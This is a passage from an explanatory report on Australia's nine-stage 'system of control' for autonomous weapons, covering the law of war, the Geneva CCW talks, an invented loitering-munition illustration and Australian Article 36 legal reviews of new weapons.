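# Australia's "system of control" for autonomous weapons and ethical military AI

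## Autonomous weapons, the law of war and Australia's starting point

Australia's "system of control" is the set of laws, policies, technical checks and military training that the government says people use to direct the Australian military's use of force. Australia described it in a 2019 paper for United Nations talks in Geneva on autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Many governments in those talks want a treaty to keep such weapons under human control. Australian officials answered that people already control a weapon through a long series of decisions that starts years before anyone takes it into battle, and that a single rule about the moment of attack is therefore unnecessary.

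### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Many warships carry a close-in weapon system, typically a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles in the last seconds before impact. Once a sailor switches it to automatic, the radar searches for objects whose speed and course match those of an incoming missile, and the gun fires at any it finds. The sailor can stop it but does not have to approve each burst.

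That gun meets the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that works to uphold the law of war. Under this definition, an autonomous weapon selects and strikes its target itself after a person has activated it. It strikes when a sensor reading matches a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle. The user therefore does not choose, and probably will not know, which object will set off a strike, or exactly when and where. The definition does not require artificial intelligence. The ICRC treats landmines, which work the same way, as rudimentary autonomous weapons.

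*Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, excludes remotely piloted drones from the definition because a pilot still picks the target and fires. A drone that also navigates by itself falls outside the definition as long as a person chooses what it hits. So does AI that only advises, such as software that sorts images or suggests a plan, because a person orders the attack.

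The Australian military makes finer distinctions about the human role. *Concept for Robotic and Autonomous Systems* (Vine, 2020), an Australian Defence Force planning document, sets out four levels of human control. The last column of the table below applies the ICRC's definition to each level.

| Level | What the person does | Example | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full human control | Controls every function, on the spot or remotely | Bomb-disposal robot | No |
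| Human in the loop | Performs a step without which the task cannot finish | Aircraft that finds targets and readies its weapons, then waits for approval | No |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop or change the outcome | Air defence in an automatic self-defence mode | Yes |
| Human starts the loop | Sets the limits and starts the system, then has no further part | Landmine | Yes |

Vine also classifies machines by how they reason. A gun that follows fixed rules is "automatic". Vine reserves "autonomous" for a system that works out its own way to reach a goal, and thought in 2020 that there might not yet be a full example. The nearest candidate was AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go. The ICRC would therefore call the same ship's gun an autonomous weapon, while an Australian planner would call it automatic.

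Diplomats also disagree about how to define autonomous weapons. In 2019, India suggested that the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission, should be a key characteristic of these weapons, but Costa Rica and Peru found that too restrictive, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. A narrow definition would leave most of the weapons that armed forces already own outside any new rule.

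### Three rules of the law of war

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, applies to all weapons, including autonomous ones. Governments agree on this but disagree about whether IHL is enough. Three IHL rules recur throughout the debate.

- **Distinction** requires forces to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives: a weapon set to strike the utility trucks that enemy soldiers are using must not strike a similar truck in which a family is fleeing.
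- **Proportionality** forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage: destroying a radar may be lawful in an empty desert and unlawful beside a crowded apartment block.
- **Precautions in attack** oblige commanders to do everything feasible to spare civilians, both before and during an attack: a crew about to bomb a bridge must call off the strike, if it still can, when buses full of civilians drive onto it and the harm would now be excessive.

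Whether an attack is lawful depends on circumstances that can change. A civilian truck that carries troops to the front is a target only while it does so. A soldier who lays down a rifle and raises both hands is surrendering, but on a sensor the movement may look much like that of a soldier about to shoot. In the ICRC's view, the law therefore requires human judgement about the particular case, and with an autonomous weapon that judgement has to come before activation, because nobody chooses a target afterwards. The commander must be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. The ICRC thinks a commander can do this only if the weapon is limited to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, operates in a restricted area for a restricted time, and is used where no civilians are present. It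 wants a treaty to impose those limits and to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand and predict.

The Army Journal article reads the same rules more permissively. A weapon that is poor at telling soldiers from civilians could still be lawful in open desert or against submarines, where there are hardly any civilians. On this reading, precautions at the planning stage are enough, so long as the assumptions behind the plan stay true while the weapon operates. The ICRC also expects the judgement to be made early, but doubts whether it stays valid for long, especially in or near a town. Vine finds it arguably foreseeable that machines will one day comply with IHL better than human operators, and that the law would then oblige states to prefer the machines.

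### The Geneva talks and "meaningful human control"

Governments discuss these questions under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, describes it as a framework convention with five protocols, each setting rules for one category of weapon, such as blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly sought another protocol.

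Talks began there in 2014, and a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) has led them since 2017. The group is open to every state in the CCW, and to observer states, international organisations and campaign groups. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, which Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin reprint in full. One affirms that IHL applies fully to these weapons. Under another, humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, and states should consider this "across the entire life cycle of the weapons system". A third allows for human–machine interaction at various stages of that cycle. This wording suits Australia's approach well. It leaves open how much control a person must have at each stage, because the states could not agree on that.

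The CCW works by consensus, so one government can block what all the others accept. At the start of the November 2026 Review Conference, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), a critical account by a supporter of binding rules, describes how the wording changed. By about two o'clock on the last morning, the draft no longer included the word "protocol" and was instead a mandate to negotiate "an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia still objected. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the draft no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

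The GGE now has 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. The 128 member states have put off deciding whether it will be legally binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Requiring consensus suits any government that considers existing law sufficient, as Australia did in 2019, because existing law stays in force if the talks fail.

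Much of the argument in Geneva turns on the phrase "meaningful human control". A British campaign group introduced it. The group calls itself Article 36, after the treaty provision that requires states to review the legality of new weapons. By the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, in May 2014, the phrase had become a major theme. The Army Journal article gives the standard three components:

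1. Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
2. They know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they do is lawful.
3. Designers and testers have made the weapon controllable, and its operators have had proper training.

Even this standard covers design, testing and training, which all come well before an attack. Its supporters disagree with Australia about whether work at those stages can replace human control during the attack itself. In 2014, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* argues that human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for control in use, and that militaries may therefore have to design and use autonomous systems at human speed.

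Lawyers also disagree about the legal status of "meaningful human control". Some regard it as a new principle of the law of war, on a par with distinction and proportionality. Others see it, as the Army Journal article does, as a consideration for design and use that commanders already meet when they follow existing law. Australia and the United States objected to the word "control" because they thought readers could interpret it in different and even contradictory ways. At American insistence, the GGE dropped "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report.

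### Why Australia wants autonomous systems

Several Australian bodies have a part in the policy. "Defence" means the Department of Defence and the Australian Defence Force (ADF), as in the Parliament of Australia's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons related issues*. The department's research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), tested Vine's concept and examined its weak points in a separate "red teaming" report. The Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade handles the diplomacy through its mission in Geneva. In *CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2018), the mission called the CCW the appropriate forum and asked for an open discussion of the benefits of autonomy in weapons as well as the challenges.

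The military case for autonomous weapons starts with the small size of Australia's force. Australia is a middle power that relies on a few large, expensive platforms, each of which does several jobs. Losing one removes a large part of the country's strength, and replacing the lost crew's training and experience can take years. Planners had long assumed that Australia could not match its regional competitors in numbers. Vine argued that many small, cheap machines, some of them expendable, could change this within planned budgets, especially once one operator can guide a swarm. Other expected gains were greater efficiency in work such as supply, faster decisions and less danger to personnel. Vine also argued that adversaries would come to fight at machine speed, and that Defence would then need to acquire such systems for a broad range of roles, including lethal ones.

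Under the plan, Defence would need a great many small, cheap machines, because each does only one job, and an industry able to replace them in wartime, but Australian manufacturing is modest. Testing also becomes harder. Engineers can check a rule-based system by feeding it inputs and confirming that it responds as designed, but a probabilistic system may respond differently once its data change.

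Speed is the factor that most directly affects human control. Vine warned that action at hypersonic or machine speed will leave people too little time to understand a situation and weigh the options, so some systems will have to make decisions themselves. If people have no time to decide at the moment of attack, any control they have must come from earlier choices. ADF planners already use terms that allow for this. They distinguish "command", which is deciding what a force is to accomplish and belongs to humans, from "control", which is deciding how and may fall to a human or a machine.

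### The claim that control runs through a weapon's whole life

In *Bridging the Legal Gap Between Principles and Standards in Military AI* (2024), Lauren Sanders, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland and former Australian Army legal officer, explains the Australian position with the example of a soldier firing a rifle. Before the shot, a government has decided to acquire that particular rifle, testers have confirmed that it performs as expected, and lawyers have confirmed that this performance meets legal standards. The soldier has learned to use the rifle and knows its limitations, and commanders have set rules for when and how soldiers may fire. All of these are human controls on the shot, and the last of them is the soldier pulling the trigger. Australia's 2019 paper groups such controls into nine stages, from national policy to evaluation after an operation.

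Nobody pulls the trigger for each shot an autonomous weapon fires. Australia's view is that control extends over the weapon's whole life and need not be exercised at any particular point in it. Sanders takes this to mean that direct human control is "not necessarily required" at the point where the weapon takes effect. Given suitable design choices and limits on deployment, a fully autonomous system could lawfully carry out lethal strikes with no human intervention after the decision to deploy it. If a weapon cannot adequately assess whether a strike would be proportionate in a particular setting, such as a town, humans would exercise control beforehand by using its programming or deployment orders to prevent it from striking there.

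## The nine stages of the system of control

One of the first questions at the GGE session that opened in Geneva on 25 March 2019 was how people take part in the use of force over the life cycle of a weapon with some autonomy. The question concerned weapons that armed forces already had, and the examples on the agenda included air defences, loitering weapons, mines and sentry guns. Australia answered with a paper titled *Australia's System of Control and Applications for Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Digital Watch's report on the morning's proceedings, *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), quotes the paper's description of a system that "incrementally builds upon itself", so that each control adds to the earlier ones. In Australia's view, this would keep people accountable and responsible for the force they use.

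The document is a working paper that Australia submitted officially and under its own name. It has the UN document number CCW/GGE.1/2019/WP.2, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive run by disarmament campaigners, lists it among six working papers from the March session. Sanders instead calls it a "non-paper", which in diplomacy usually means an unofficial text that a government circulates to try out an idea without committing itself. The paper records Australia's position and isn't binding on anyone, but members of the ADF have to obey the laws and orders it describes.

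*Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security & Defence* (Devitt and Copeland, 2021) quotes Vine, who describes the working paper on the system of control as the second of two that Australia submitted "in an attempt to demonstrate how existing international humanitarian law is sufficient". The first, from 2018, explained how Australia reviews the legality of weapons. Australia therefore used the nine stages to argue against new rules as well as to describe its own practice. The paper explains how the controls should work but doesn't measure how well they have worked.

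The stages are:

1. Legal and policy framework
2. Design and development
3. Testing, evaluation and review
4. Acceptance, training and certification
5. Pre-deployment selection
6. Weapon use parameters
7. Pre-deployment certification and training
8. Strategic and military controls for the use of force
9. After-action evaluation

Very little in this list is specific to autonomous weapons. Sanders regards the system as a reframing of how Australia already buys weapons and uses force, so offices in Defence already do the work of each stage. The whole sequence may take decades for a single weapon.

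### From government policy to a weapon in service

The government is responsible for the legal and policy framework. Ministers start from Australia's treaties, its domestic law and their view of the threats it faces. They then publish White Papers, strategic reviews and AI strategies that set out what capabilities Defence should acquire and the broad circumstances in which it may use them. Since March 2026 the framework has also included the Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026), which lists lawfulness as the first of three requirements.

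Some of this law binds engineers directly. Australia has joined the treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions, so no project team may propose either. Most of the law of war is less definite. The proportionality rule, for example, sets no number that an engineer can design to, so somebody at a later stage has to work out what it requires of a particular machine.

In the design and development stage, Defence project staff, scientists and contractors turn the government's requirement into a specification and then into a weapon. Many later controls are possible only if engineers build them in at this stage. A commander cannot call back a weapon that has no radio receiver, or confine a weapon to one valley if it cannot determine its location. Vine also wanted Defence to plan data collection early in the acquisition process. Datasets take time to gather, and a system that arrives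 without data suited to its role and surroundings will not be ready for operations.

Vine's imaginary armed aircraft, which needs a person's approval before it attacks, illustrates such design choices. It flies itself to wherever it can best carry out its mission, though a person supervises take-off and landing. It sorts the objects its sensors detect into categories, an operator corrects the mistakes, and the software learns from the corrections. If the radio link fails, the aircraft does not attack, and it limits its own learning because it might otherwise absorb errors that no operator could correct. Both safeguards operate when nobody can reach the aircraft, so they depend on a designer having planned for a broken link years earlier.

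In the testing, evaluation and review stage, testers and lawyers check whether the contractor has delivered what Defence ordered and whether Australia may lawfully use it. According to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Test and Evaluation Roadmap*, testing aims to gather information for assessing a system "with known confidence" and to confirm whether a risk stays within acceptable boundaries. Lawyers use the test results and the developer's data in the Article 36 review. If they find that the weapon would be lawful only in some circumstances, everyone who handles it afterwards must limit its use to those circumstances.

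This stage is fairly simple for the soldier's rifle that Sanders uses to explain the system. Testers fire the rifle and count how often the bullet lands within a certain distance of the mark. An autonomous weapon needs several separate tests. One checks whether the software interprets the sensor data well enough to recognise the objects it may strike. Another checks whether the weapon can detect that something else has moved within the blast radius and break off the attack. A good result on one test is not evidence that the weapon will pass the others.

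Vine observes that Defence's existing test programmes sort systems into trusted and not trusted. For systems that learn or reason, Vine prefers to speak of trustworthiness, which comes in degrees and depends on the situation. On this view, testers show that a system gives consistently valid results across a range of scenarios, and commanders use this to judge whether to rely on it in the one they face. Testers should therefore give commanders a description of the conditions in which the weapon works, rather than a simple pass.

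The next stage is acceptance, training and certification. The head of the service that will own the weapon, such as the Chief of Army, decides whether to accept it based on the test report and the legal review. The service then writes the limits into manuals and trains operators until they qualify.

Operators of an autonomous weapon have more to learn than a soldier with a rifle because they must predict what the weapon will do out of their sight. Vine expected some personnel to distrust a machine they did not understand and others to trust it too much because they had never seen it fail. Exercises are the usual remedy for both problems. Devitt's *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) argues that people need to learn how a system behaves through exercises, trials and experience in theatre before they can be confident that it will identify legitimate targets.

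### Preparing for an operation

Once a weapon is in service, operational commanders take over the decisions from procurement staff. At pre-deployment selection, planners start with a mission from the government and a list of weapons that the services have accepted, each with its limits, and choose which units and weapons to send. Leaving a weapon at home is the simplest control in the sequence, and a reliable one, because forces cannot misuse a weapon they do not have in theatre. The choice also depends on the location. If testers have cleared a munition only for the open sea, planners should not send it on an operation in a harbour town.

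Weapon use parameters limit the targets, location, duration and mode of the chosen weapon's use in a particular operation. Commanders and their legal advisers set them, using the conditions from the legal review and intelligence about the area. In Vine's concept, commanders match the level of human control to the system's technical ability and the risk of the scenario. A ship's gun might therefore run in automatic mode in mid-ocean but need an operator's approval for each engagement near a shipping lane. Sanders expects orders for AI systems to be more detailed than those for other weapons, because they will have to specify which uses a commander may authorise and at which points in planning a strike staff may rely on a machine.

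These limits have to make up for what testing could not settle. In its 2019 working paper for the same GGE session, the ICRC argues that every autonomous weapon is unpredictable to some degree because it interacts with its surroundings. Restricting the task, time and area might reduce this unpredictability somewhat. Machine learning adds another kind of unpredictability, which comes from the software itself. Confining the weapon to a small area limits how many people a mistake can affect, but does not make the software less likely to misidentify what is there.

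In pre-deployment certification and training, crews who already know how to operate the weapon learn to operate it under the orders for their mission. They study the terrain and the local pattern of civilian life, rehearse the rules of engagement and practise stopping an attack. Their commander then certifies them as ready or keeps them back. Sanders thinks one of the real tests of the system is whether operators understand a weapon's limits when they take it into an unfamiliar situation.

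The numbered stages can overlap. Rules of engagement belong to the stage after training, among the controls on force, but crews cannot rehearse them until they are written. In practice, lawyers and planners would draft the rules while the crews train.

### Using force and evaluating the results

Strategic and military controls for the use of force extend from the government, which decides whether to use force at all, to the person who holds the weapon. The ADF's senior commanders issue rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and how forces may use force in a given operation, and targeting directives, which add detail on what forces may strike and who can approve it. Commanders then follow the ADF's six-step targeting process, which Sanders explains brings the law on the conduct of hostilities into the planning of each strike. They use the parameters from the earlier stages and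 the latest intelligence to decide whether to order an attack.

Responsibility at this stage follows the chain of command. Under ADF doctrine, command includes responsibility for using available resources effectively. Devitt and Copeland take those resources to include AI, so the commander decides how and when to deploy it and is accountable for that decision.

Australia gave much the same answer eight months later in a separate negotiation about the use of bombs and artillery in towns. In the Australian Government's *Explosive Weapons in Populated Areas* (2019), the delegation said the appropriate way to deal with these weapons was through "robust targeting processes" that strictly follow existing law. In both negotiations, other governments proposed a new commitment about a kind of weapon or a way of using it, and Australia pointed to the quality of its own decision-making.

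At the end of this stage, a soldier with a rifle can see the target, or at least where the bullet will go, and can still decide not to fire. Unless someone is watching an autonomous weapon and can intervene, its programming or the limits on its use must account for everything the soldier would have noticed in the final second.

After-action evaluation starts with the weapon's logs, imagery of the damage, the crew's account and any report of civilian harm. Commanders, lawyers and engineers compare what happened with what the earlier stages had led them to expect. Sanders describes this evaluation as a feedback loop that connects all the stages. A commander can apply the lessons the same night by changing the parameters for the next day's flights, but a training school needs weeks or months to change a course, and a new design or a change in government policy may take years.

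The loop has an additional purpose when a weapon can learn. Vine wanted Defence to verify such systems before, during and after operations, because without continual checks they may develop biases from the data and surroundings they encounter. Unlike a rifle, which only wears, a learning system may return from an operation behaving differently from when it was tested.

### One loitering munition, from policy to evaluation

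The weapon, the operation and all the numbers in the following illustration are invented. A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area, looks for a target and dives into it. This one targets the radars of surface-to-air missile batteries by comparing the radio signals it picks up with a stored library of radar "signatures". The United States' *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019) describes a missile that recognises its target in the same way, but in that scenario an operator has already identified a particular battery and the sensors help the missile hit it. The crew of the loitering munition launch it without knowing which radar it will find, if any.

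The story begins with the legal and policy framework. The government wants the ADF to be able to destroy enemy air defences without risking pilots, and restricts the project to weapons that attack equipment. During design, engineers load signatures for five types of radar. They add a camera to detect civilian vehicles near the target, a map boundary the munition will not cross, and a radio that lets the crew recall it until ten seconds before impact. If the munition loses its radio link or satellite navigation, it flies out to sea and ditches.

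Testers then fly it against real and fake radars. The camera detects a civilian vehicle near the target in 97 of 100 trials on open ground, but in only 71 of 100 among buildings. One of the five signatures is hard to distinguish from that of a civilian weather radar. The lawyers conclude that Australia may use the munition only in open country and only against the other four types. The Chief of Army accepts it on those terms, which are also written into the manual, and the operators qualify.

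Two years later, the government sends a force to a coast where the enemy has mobile missile batteries. At pre-deployment selection, the planners choose the munition for a thinly populated peninsula and rule it out for the port city nearby. They set its parameters as a box on the map, a one-hour time limit and two permitted radar types, because a neutral neighbour operates the others. Before the crews leave, they practise recalling the munition when a vehicle appears late in its dive. One crew is repeatedly too slow, so its commander does not certify it.

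On the morning of the attack, the force commander has approval under the rules of engagement to strike air defences. New imagery shows farm workers on foot in the north of the box, and the camera is no help with people on foot. The commander removes the northern part of the box, cuts the time to 40 minutes and orders the launch.

| Limit | As built | After testing and legal review | Parameters for the operation | On the day |
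|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Anywhere within range | Open country, at least 1 km from any town | One box, 12 km by 8 km | Southern part, 12 km by 5 km |
| Duration | 3 hours | 2 hours | 1 hour | 40 minutes |
| Target type | Five types of radar | Four types | Two types | Two types |
| Breaks off if it sees a civilian vehicle within | 50 m or more, as the crew chooses | 150 m | 200 m | 200 m |

Each stage sets limits within those set by the stage before it. The design limits what the munition can do, the legal review limits what it may do in any operation, the parameters limit what it may do in this operation, and the commander's order limits what it may do on a particular occasion. This works only if people at later stages can tighten the limits but not loosen them. If the commander could switch the fifth radar type back on, the lawyers' condition would not be binding. According to Sanders,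 Australia still needs to specify how restrictions from one stage will be enforced at the next.

Twenty minutes after launch, the munition detects a permitted signal inside the box. Its camera finds no civilian vehicle within 200 metres, the crew see no reason to recall it, and the munition destroys the radar. People had chosen the type of radar, the 60-square-kilometre box and a 40-minute period, but not that particular radar. One of them had judged that morning that any radar of that type in the box during that period would be a lawful target.

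The engineers gave the crew the ability to recall the munition, but no stage in the sequence required it. The ICRC's working paper treated supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon as the "absolute minimum". According to Sanders, a munition without any radio could also be lawful under the Australian approach.

At the after-action evaluation, analysts review the recordings. On one flight, the software mistook a tractor and trailer 120 metres from the radar for a military truck. Both vehicles were empty, and nobody was hurt. The finding leads to changes at the earlier stages. The commander changes the parameters to bar the munition from farmland for the rest of the harvest. Trainers add the recording to the course. Engineers collect pictures of farm machinery and retrain the camera's software. Officials in Canberra propose requiring all such weapons to send live video to their crews,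 which would become part of the policy framework for the next design.

### What the stages leave open

The nine stages don't specify whether a munition with retrained software should go back to testing, evaluation and review, or whether the unit may load the update and fly the next day. The retrained software should recognise tractors better, but retraining can also change how it responds to things it used to get right. Testers and lawyers have assessed only the earlier version.

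The nine stages do not settle this. After-action evaluation is linked to every earlier stage, but a link is not a rule about when somebody must use it. Australia would need to say which events send a weapon back, how far back, and whether forces may go on using it in the meantime. A software update is the obvious event, and there are less obvious ones:

- The enemy introduces a new radar, and intelligence staff add its signature to the library. No programmer has touched the code, but the munition can now attack something that it could not attack last week.
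- A commander wants to use the munition against radars on ships in a busy strait. The weapon is the same, but nobody has tested whether the camera can tell a fishing boat from a naval launch.
- Civilians start to return to the peninsula. Neither the weapon nor its task has changed, and yet the judgement behind the parameters is out of date.

Existing law covers part of this, because Article 36 requires a review of any "new" weapon. Whether a review is required then depends on what counts as new, and the rule applies poorly to the returning civilians because they change the circumstances without changing the weapon. Other governments have wanted a more explicit duty. Austria's *Revised working paper*, submitted to the UN in 2023, would require states to constantly reassess any change in how a system functions, from research through to use. It specifically includes machine learning and the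 datasets a system depends on. Under that wording, both the retrained camera and the new radar signature would require a reassessment.

The stages also set no numerical thresholds. In the illustration, the camera detected a vehicle in 97 of 100 trials on open ground, and the lawyers accepted that. Other lawyers might have insisted on 99, or accepted 90 in desert where vehicles rarely pass. Sanders argues that someone must decide, as a matter of policy, what level of performance complies with the law in a given setting.

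The danger from a given error rate depends on where the weapon is used, as the desert example shows, so Australia has a reasonable defence for not setting a single threshold. One number for every weapon and place would be too strict for some and too lax for others. But this supports setting several thresholds, each for a particular kind of target and terrain. Without any, it is unclear how testers would know what they are testing for.

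Without thresholds it is also hard to add up the risks that different people accept at different stages. Suppose that the munition matches a radar signature correctly on 98 flights in 100, stays inside its box on 99, and detects a nearby civilian vehicle on 97 of every 100 flights when one is present. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three functions work on a flight with a vehicle near the target is 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.97, or about 94 per cent, so at least one fails on roughly six such flights in a hundred. Most of those failures would harm nobody. Still, the engineers accepted a risk of 2 per cent, the testers 1 per cent and the lawyers 3 per cent, and no one was asked to accept the combined risk of about 6 per cent. Sanders wants Australia to work out how each accepted risk contributes to the total, which would require an office that can examine all the stages and has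 a figure from each.

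## How Australia reviews the legality of new weapons

Before the Australian military may use a new weapon, lawyers in the Department of Defence must determine whether using it would break international law. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. In the nine-stage system of control, this review is in the same stage as testing, and a mistake in the review can carry through to the attack.

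### What Article 36 requires

A state has to make this determination when it studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The duty starts at the study stage, so lawyers are involved while the weapon is still an idea and engineers can change it cheaply. A state must also review a finished weapon it buys from someone else, because the duty covers acquisition and adoption.

The lawyers must work out whether using the weapon would "in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the protocol or by any other international law that binds the state. A laser designed to blind people is prohibited in all circumstances because a treaty bans it. Most weapons are lawful against some targets and in some places. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes Article 36 as a gatekeeper, meaning that states must keep out weapons that would always be unlawful and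 attach conditions to those that would sometimes be unlawful.

Article 36 also covers any new "means or method of warfare", but its drafters did not define these terms. According to *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), Germany's definition of a means of warfare includes any object that is not itself a weapon but directly influences a force's ability to attack or defend. A method is a plan, concept or doctrine. Software can fit such definitions, and Australia has told the United Nations that a cyber capability could require a review in certain circumstances.

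AI that identifies targets for a weapon clearly needs a legal review, but it is less clear whether an AI-guided vessel that only gathers intelligence needs one. Netta Goussac, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), and Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland, discuss such cases in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025). They think states lose much of the value of reviews if they argue too narrowly over whether something is "new" or a "weapon". They consider it more useful to ask whether international law regulates anything the system does.

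### The Australian procedure

Australia submitted a working paper on its procedure, *The Australian Article 36 Review Process*, to the GGE's August 2018 meeting (listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2018 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*). A 2020 order to staff and a guide for the reviewing lawyers, which the ADF revised in 2024, show how the procedure works inside Defence.

The Australian Department of Defence's *Defence Instruction Administrative Policy* (2020) required anyone in Defence whose work involved studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new or "materially modified" weapon to engage Defence Legal, the department's legal branch. Contractors had to do the same if their contracts required it. They had to engage Defence Legal at every formal decision gate, where officials decide whether a project should continue. Defence Legal then had to complete a review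 before the weapon entered service. The instruction was due to run until July 2023. The AI policy of March 2026 again commits Defence to these reviews, according to The Conversation's *Australia's new military AI policy comes at a crucial time* (2026).

This arrangement depends on the team recognising that it is working on a weapon. Programmers who write software to sort drone images may not realise that they are, even if another team later connects the software to a missile.

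Colonel Damian Copeland, then the ADF's director of operations and international law, described the revised guide in the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024). Part I of the guide covers definitions, the process and each person's responsibilities. Part II sets out the traditional review for legal officers, and Part III adds analysis for new technology, including autonomous weapons. The traditional review has four broad steps, which the table applies to the invented radar-hunting munition from the previous section.

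| Step | What the lawyers ask | The radar-hunting munition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Need for a review | Is this a new weapon, means or method of warfare? | Yes, so the review goes ahead |
| 2. Specific rules | Does a treaty or other rule ban or restrict this type of weapon? | No, but if the warhead scattered bomblets, the ban on cluster munitions would rule it out |
| 3. General rules | Would it cause unnecessary suffering, or have effects that nobody can direct or limit? | The lawyers examine the blast and fragments, and whether the munition can hit a particular radar |
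| 4. National policy | Has the government set limits beyond the law? | Yes, it may attack only equipment |

Step 2 can take a while because it can involve many treaties and other rules. Legal reference material that Defence released with the 2020 order lists treaties from an 1868 declaration against small explosive projectiles to the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions. It also lists treaties on outer space, nuclear testing and altering the environment for hostile purposes. The final entry covers every other international rule that binds Australia.

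The lawyers rely on evidence from other people. Other countries' procedures, which Boulanin and Verbruggen collected from nine governments, give an idea of the evidence reviewers need. German reviewers normally receive a complete technical description of the weapon, including its reliability and any risks that remain when a crew uses it as intended. Where relevant, they also receive medical opinions on its effects on the human body and a description of its effects on the environment. Belgium's review commission can run its own tests or use results from other states.

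The lawyers can find the weapon lawful, lawful under certain conditions, or unlawful. Conditions are common. Boulanin and Verbruggen report, for example, that the Netherlands had approved only a very few types of weapon or ammunition without conditions. In *Developing an approach to the legal review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Sanders and Copeland (2020) expect proper reviews to stop autonomous weapons that are inherently unlawful, and to restrict others in circumstances where they cannot comply with the law predictably and reliably.

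The finding then goes to the people who decide on the purchase, together with technical, strategic and financial advice. Goussac and Liivoja think a finding that the weapon's normal use is unlawful should override any advice in its favour. If the finding is favourable, officials can still reject the weapon for other reasons, such as cost or ethics.

The guide is public, and the podcast Responsible Bytes links to a copy. Copeland wrote in March 2024 that, until recently, no state had published its approach to reviewing autonomous weapons. Outsiders can learn from the guide which questions Australian lawyers ask, but not what they concluded about a particular weapon.

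### When the weapon selects the target

In a traditional review, lawyers check whether anyone could lawfully use the weapon as its designers intended. The commander and the soldier later decide whether a particular attack complies with the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions. For a rifle, the lawyers assess the bullet, and the soldier decides whether it would be lawful to shoot a particular person.

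Software in an autonomous weapon does part of the soldier's work, so if lawyers examine only the warhead, nobody will have checked whether the software can do that work lawfully. Copeland argues that, unless states agree on new rules, the legal risk comes more from how forces use the weapon than from the weapon itself. A review therefore has to cover the targeting rules that it could previously leave to the user. Australian reviewers may already have considered these rules before 2024, since the reference material released with the 2020 order cites the protocol's articles on excessive civilian harm and on precautions in attack.

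It is much harder to predict how software will select targets than how a bullet will fly. Goussac and Liivoja (2026), in *Legal Reviews of Military AI*, identify three reasons:

- **Opacity.** Engineers may be unable to trace how a system got from its input to its output. A long run of correct answers then gives them little idea of what might cause a wrong one.
- **Brittleness.** Performance can fall when conditions differ from those in the training data. A recogniser trained on vehicles in dry grassland might do badly after heavy rain has covered them in mud.
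- **Tampering.** An enemy who gets into the training data could teach the software to misclassify a certain object. Tests under normal conditions might never reveal it.

Reliability also depends on the user. According to *Reliability standards for autonomous weapons*, reviewers should ask whether a system is reliable for a given task when a given person uses it. A recogniser that is good enough for a trained crew that can call off an attack might be too poor for a crew that cannot.

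The manufacturer often knows most about how the software performs, but the state has to carry out the review. Goussac and Liivoja warn that trade secrets, fear of liability and security classification may keep the necessary data from the state's lawyers. Even with the data, reviewers may lack the expertise to interpret them. Defence can improve its access to the data by requiring it in the contract. DSTG's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (2021) proposes that the contractor write an assurance plan, which would also inform Article 36 reviews.

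A legal review's finding may also go out of date. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* describes a symposium scenario in which enemy soldiers put tyres on their tanks, so the attacking force's sensors no longer recognise the tanks as military objectives. Engineers update the software, and the enemy then changes the disguise. To keep up, the attacker may need to update its weapons within hours, but lawyers conducting a conventional review assume that the weapon will not change after they assess it.

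### Reviewing a weapon function by function

Copeland proposes to address the software problem with a "functional review", which adds a step to the four traditional ones. For each task that the law of war regulates and that the weapon will perform itself, the lawyers examine whether the software can perform it lawfully. They can do this after the traditional steps if the ADF is adding AI to a weapon already in service, or before them if the weapon is new.

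The radar-hunting munition has one such function when its camera looks for civilian vehicles and breaks off the attack if it finds one too close. Under Copeland's scheme, a review of that function might go as follows:

1. The lawyers identify the legal rule. Here it is the duty to take precautions, which can mean calling off an attack.
2. They identify the standard of compliance, such as how often the camera must detect a vehicle.
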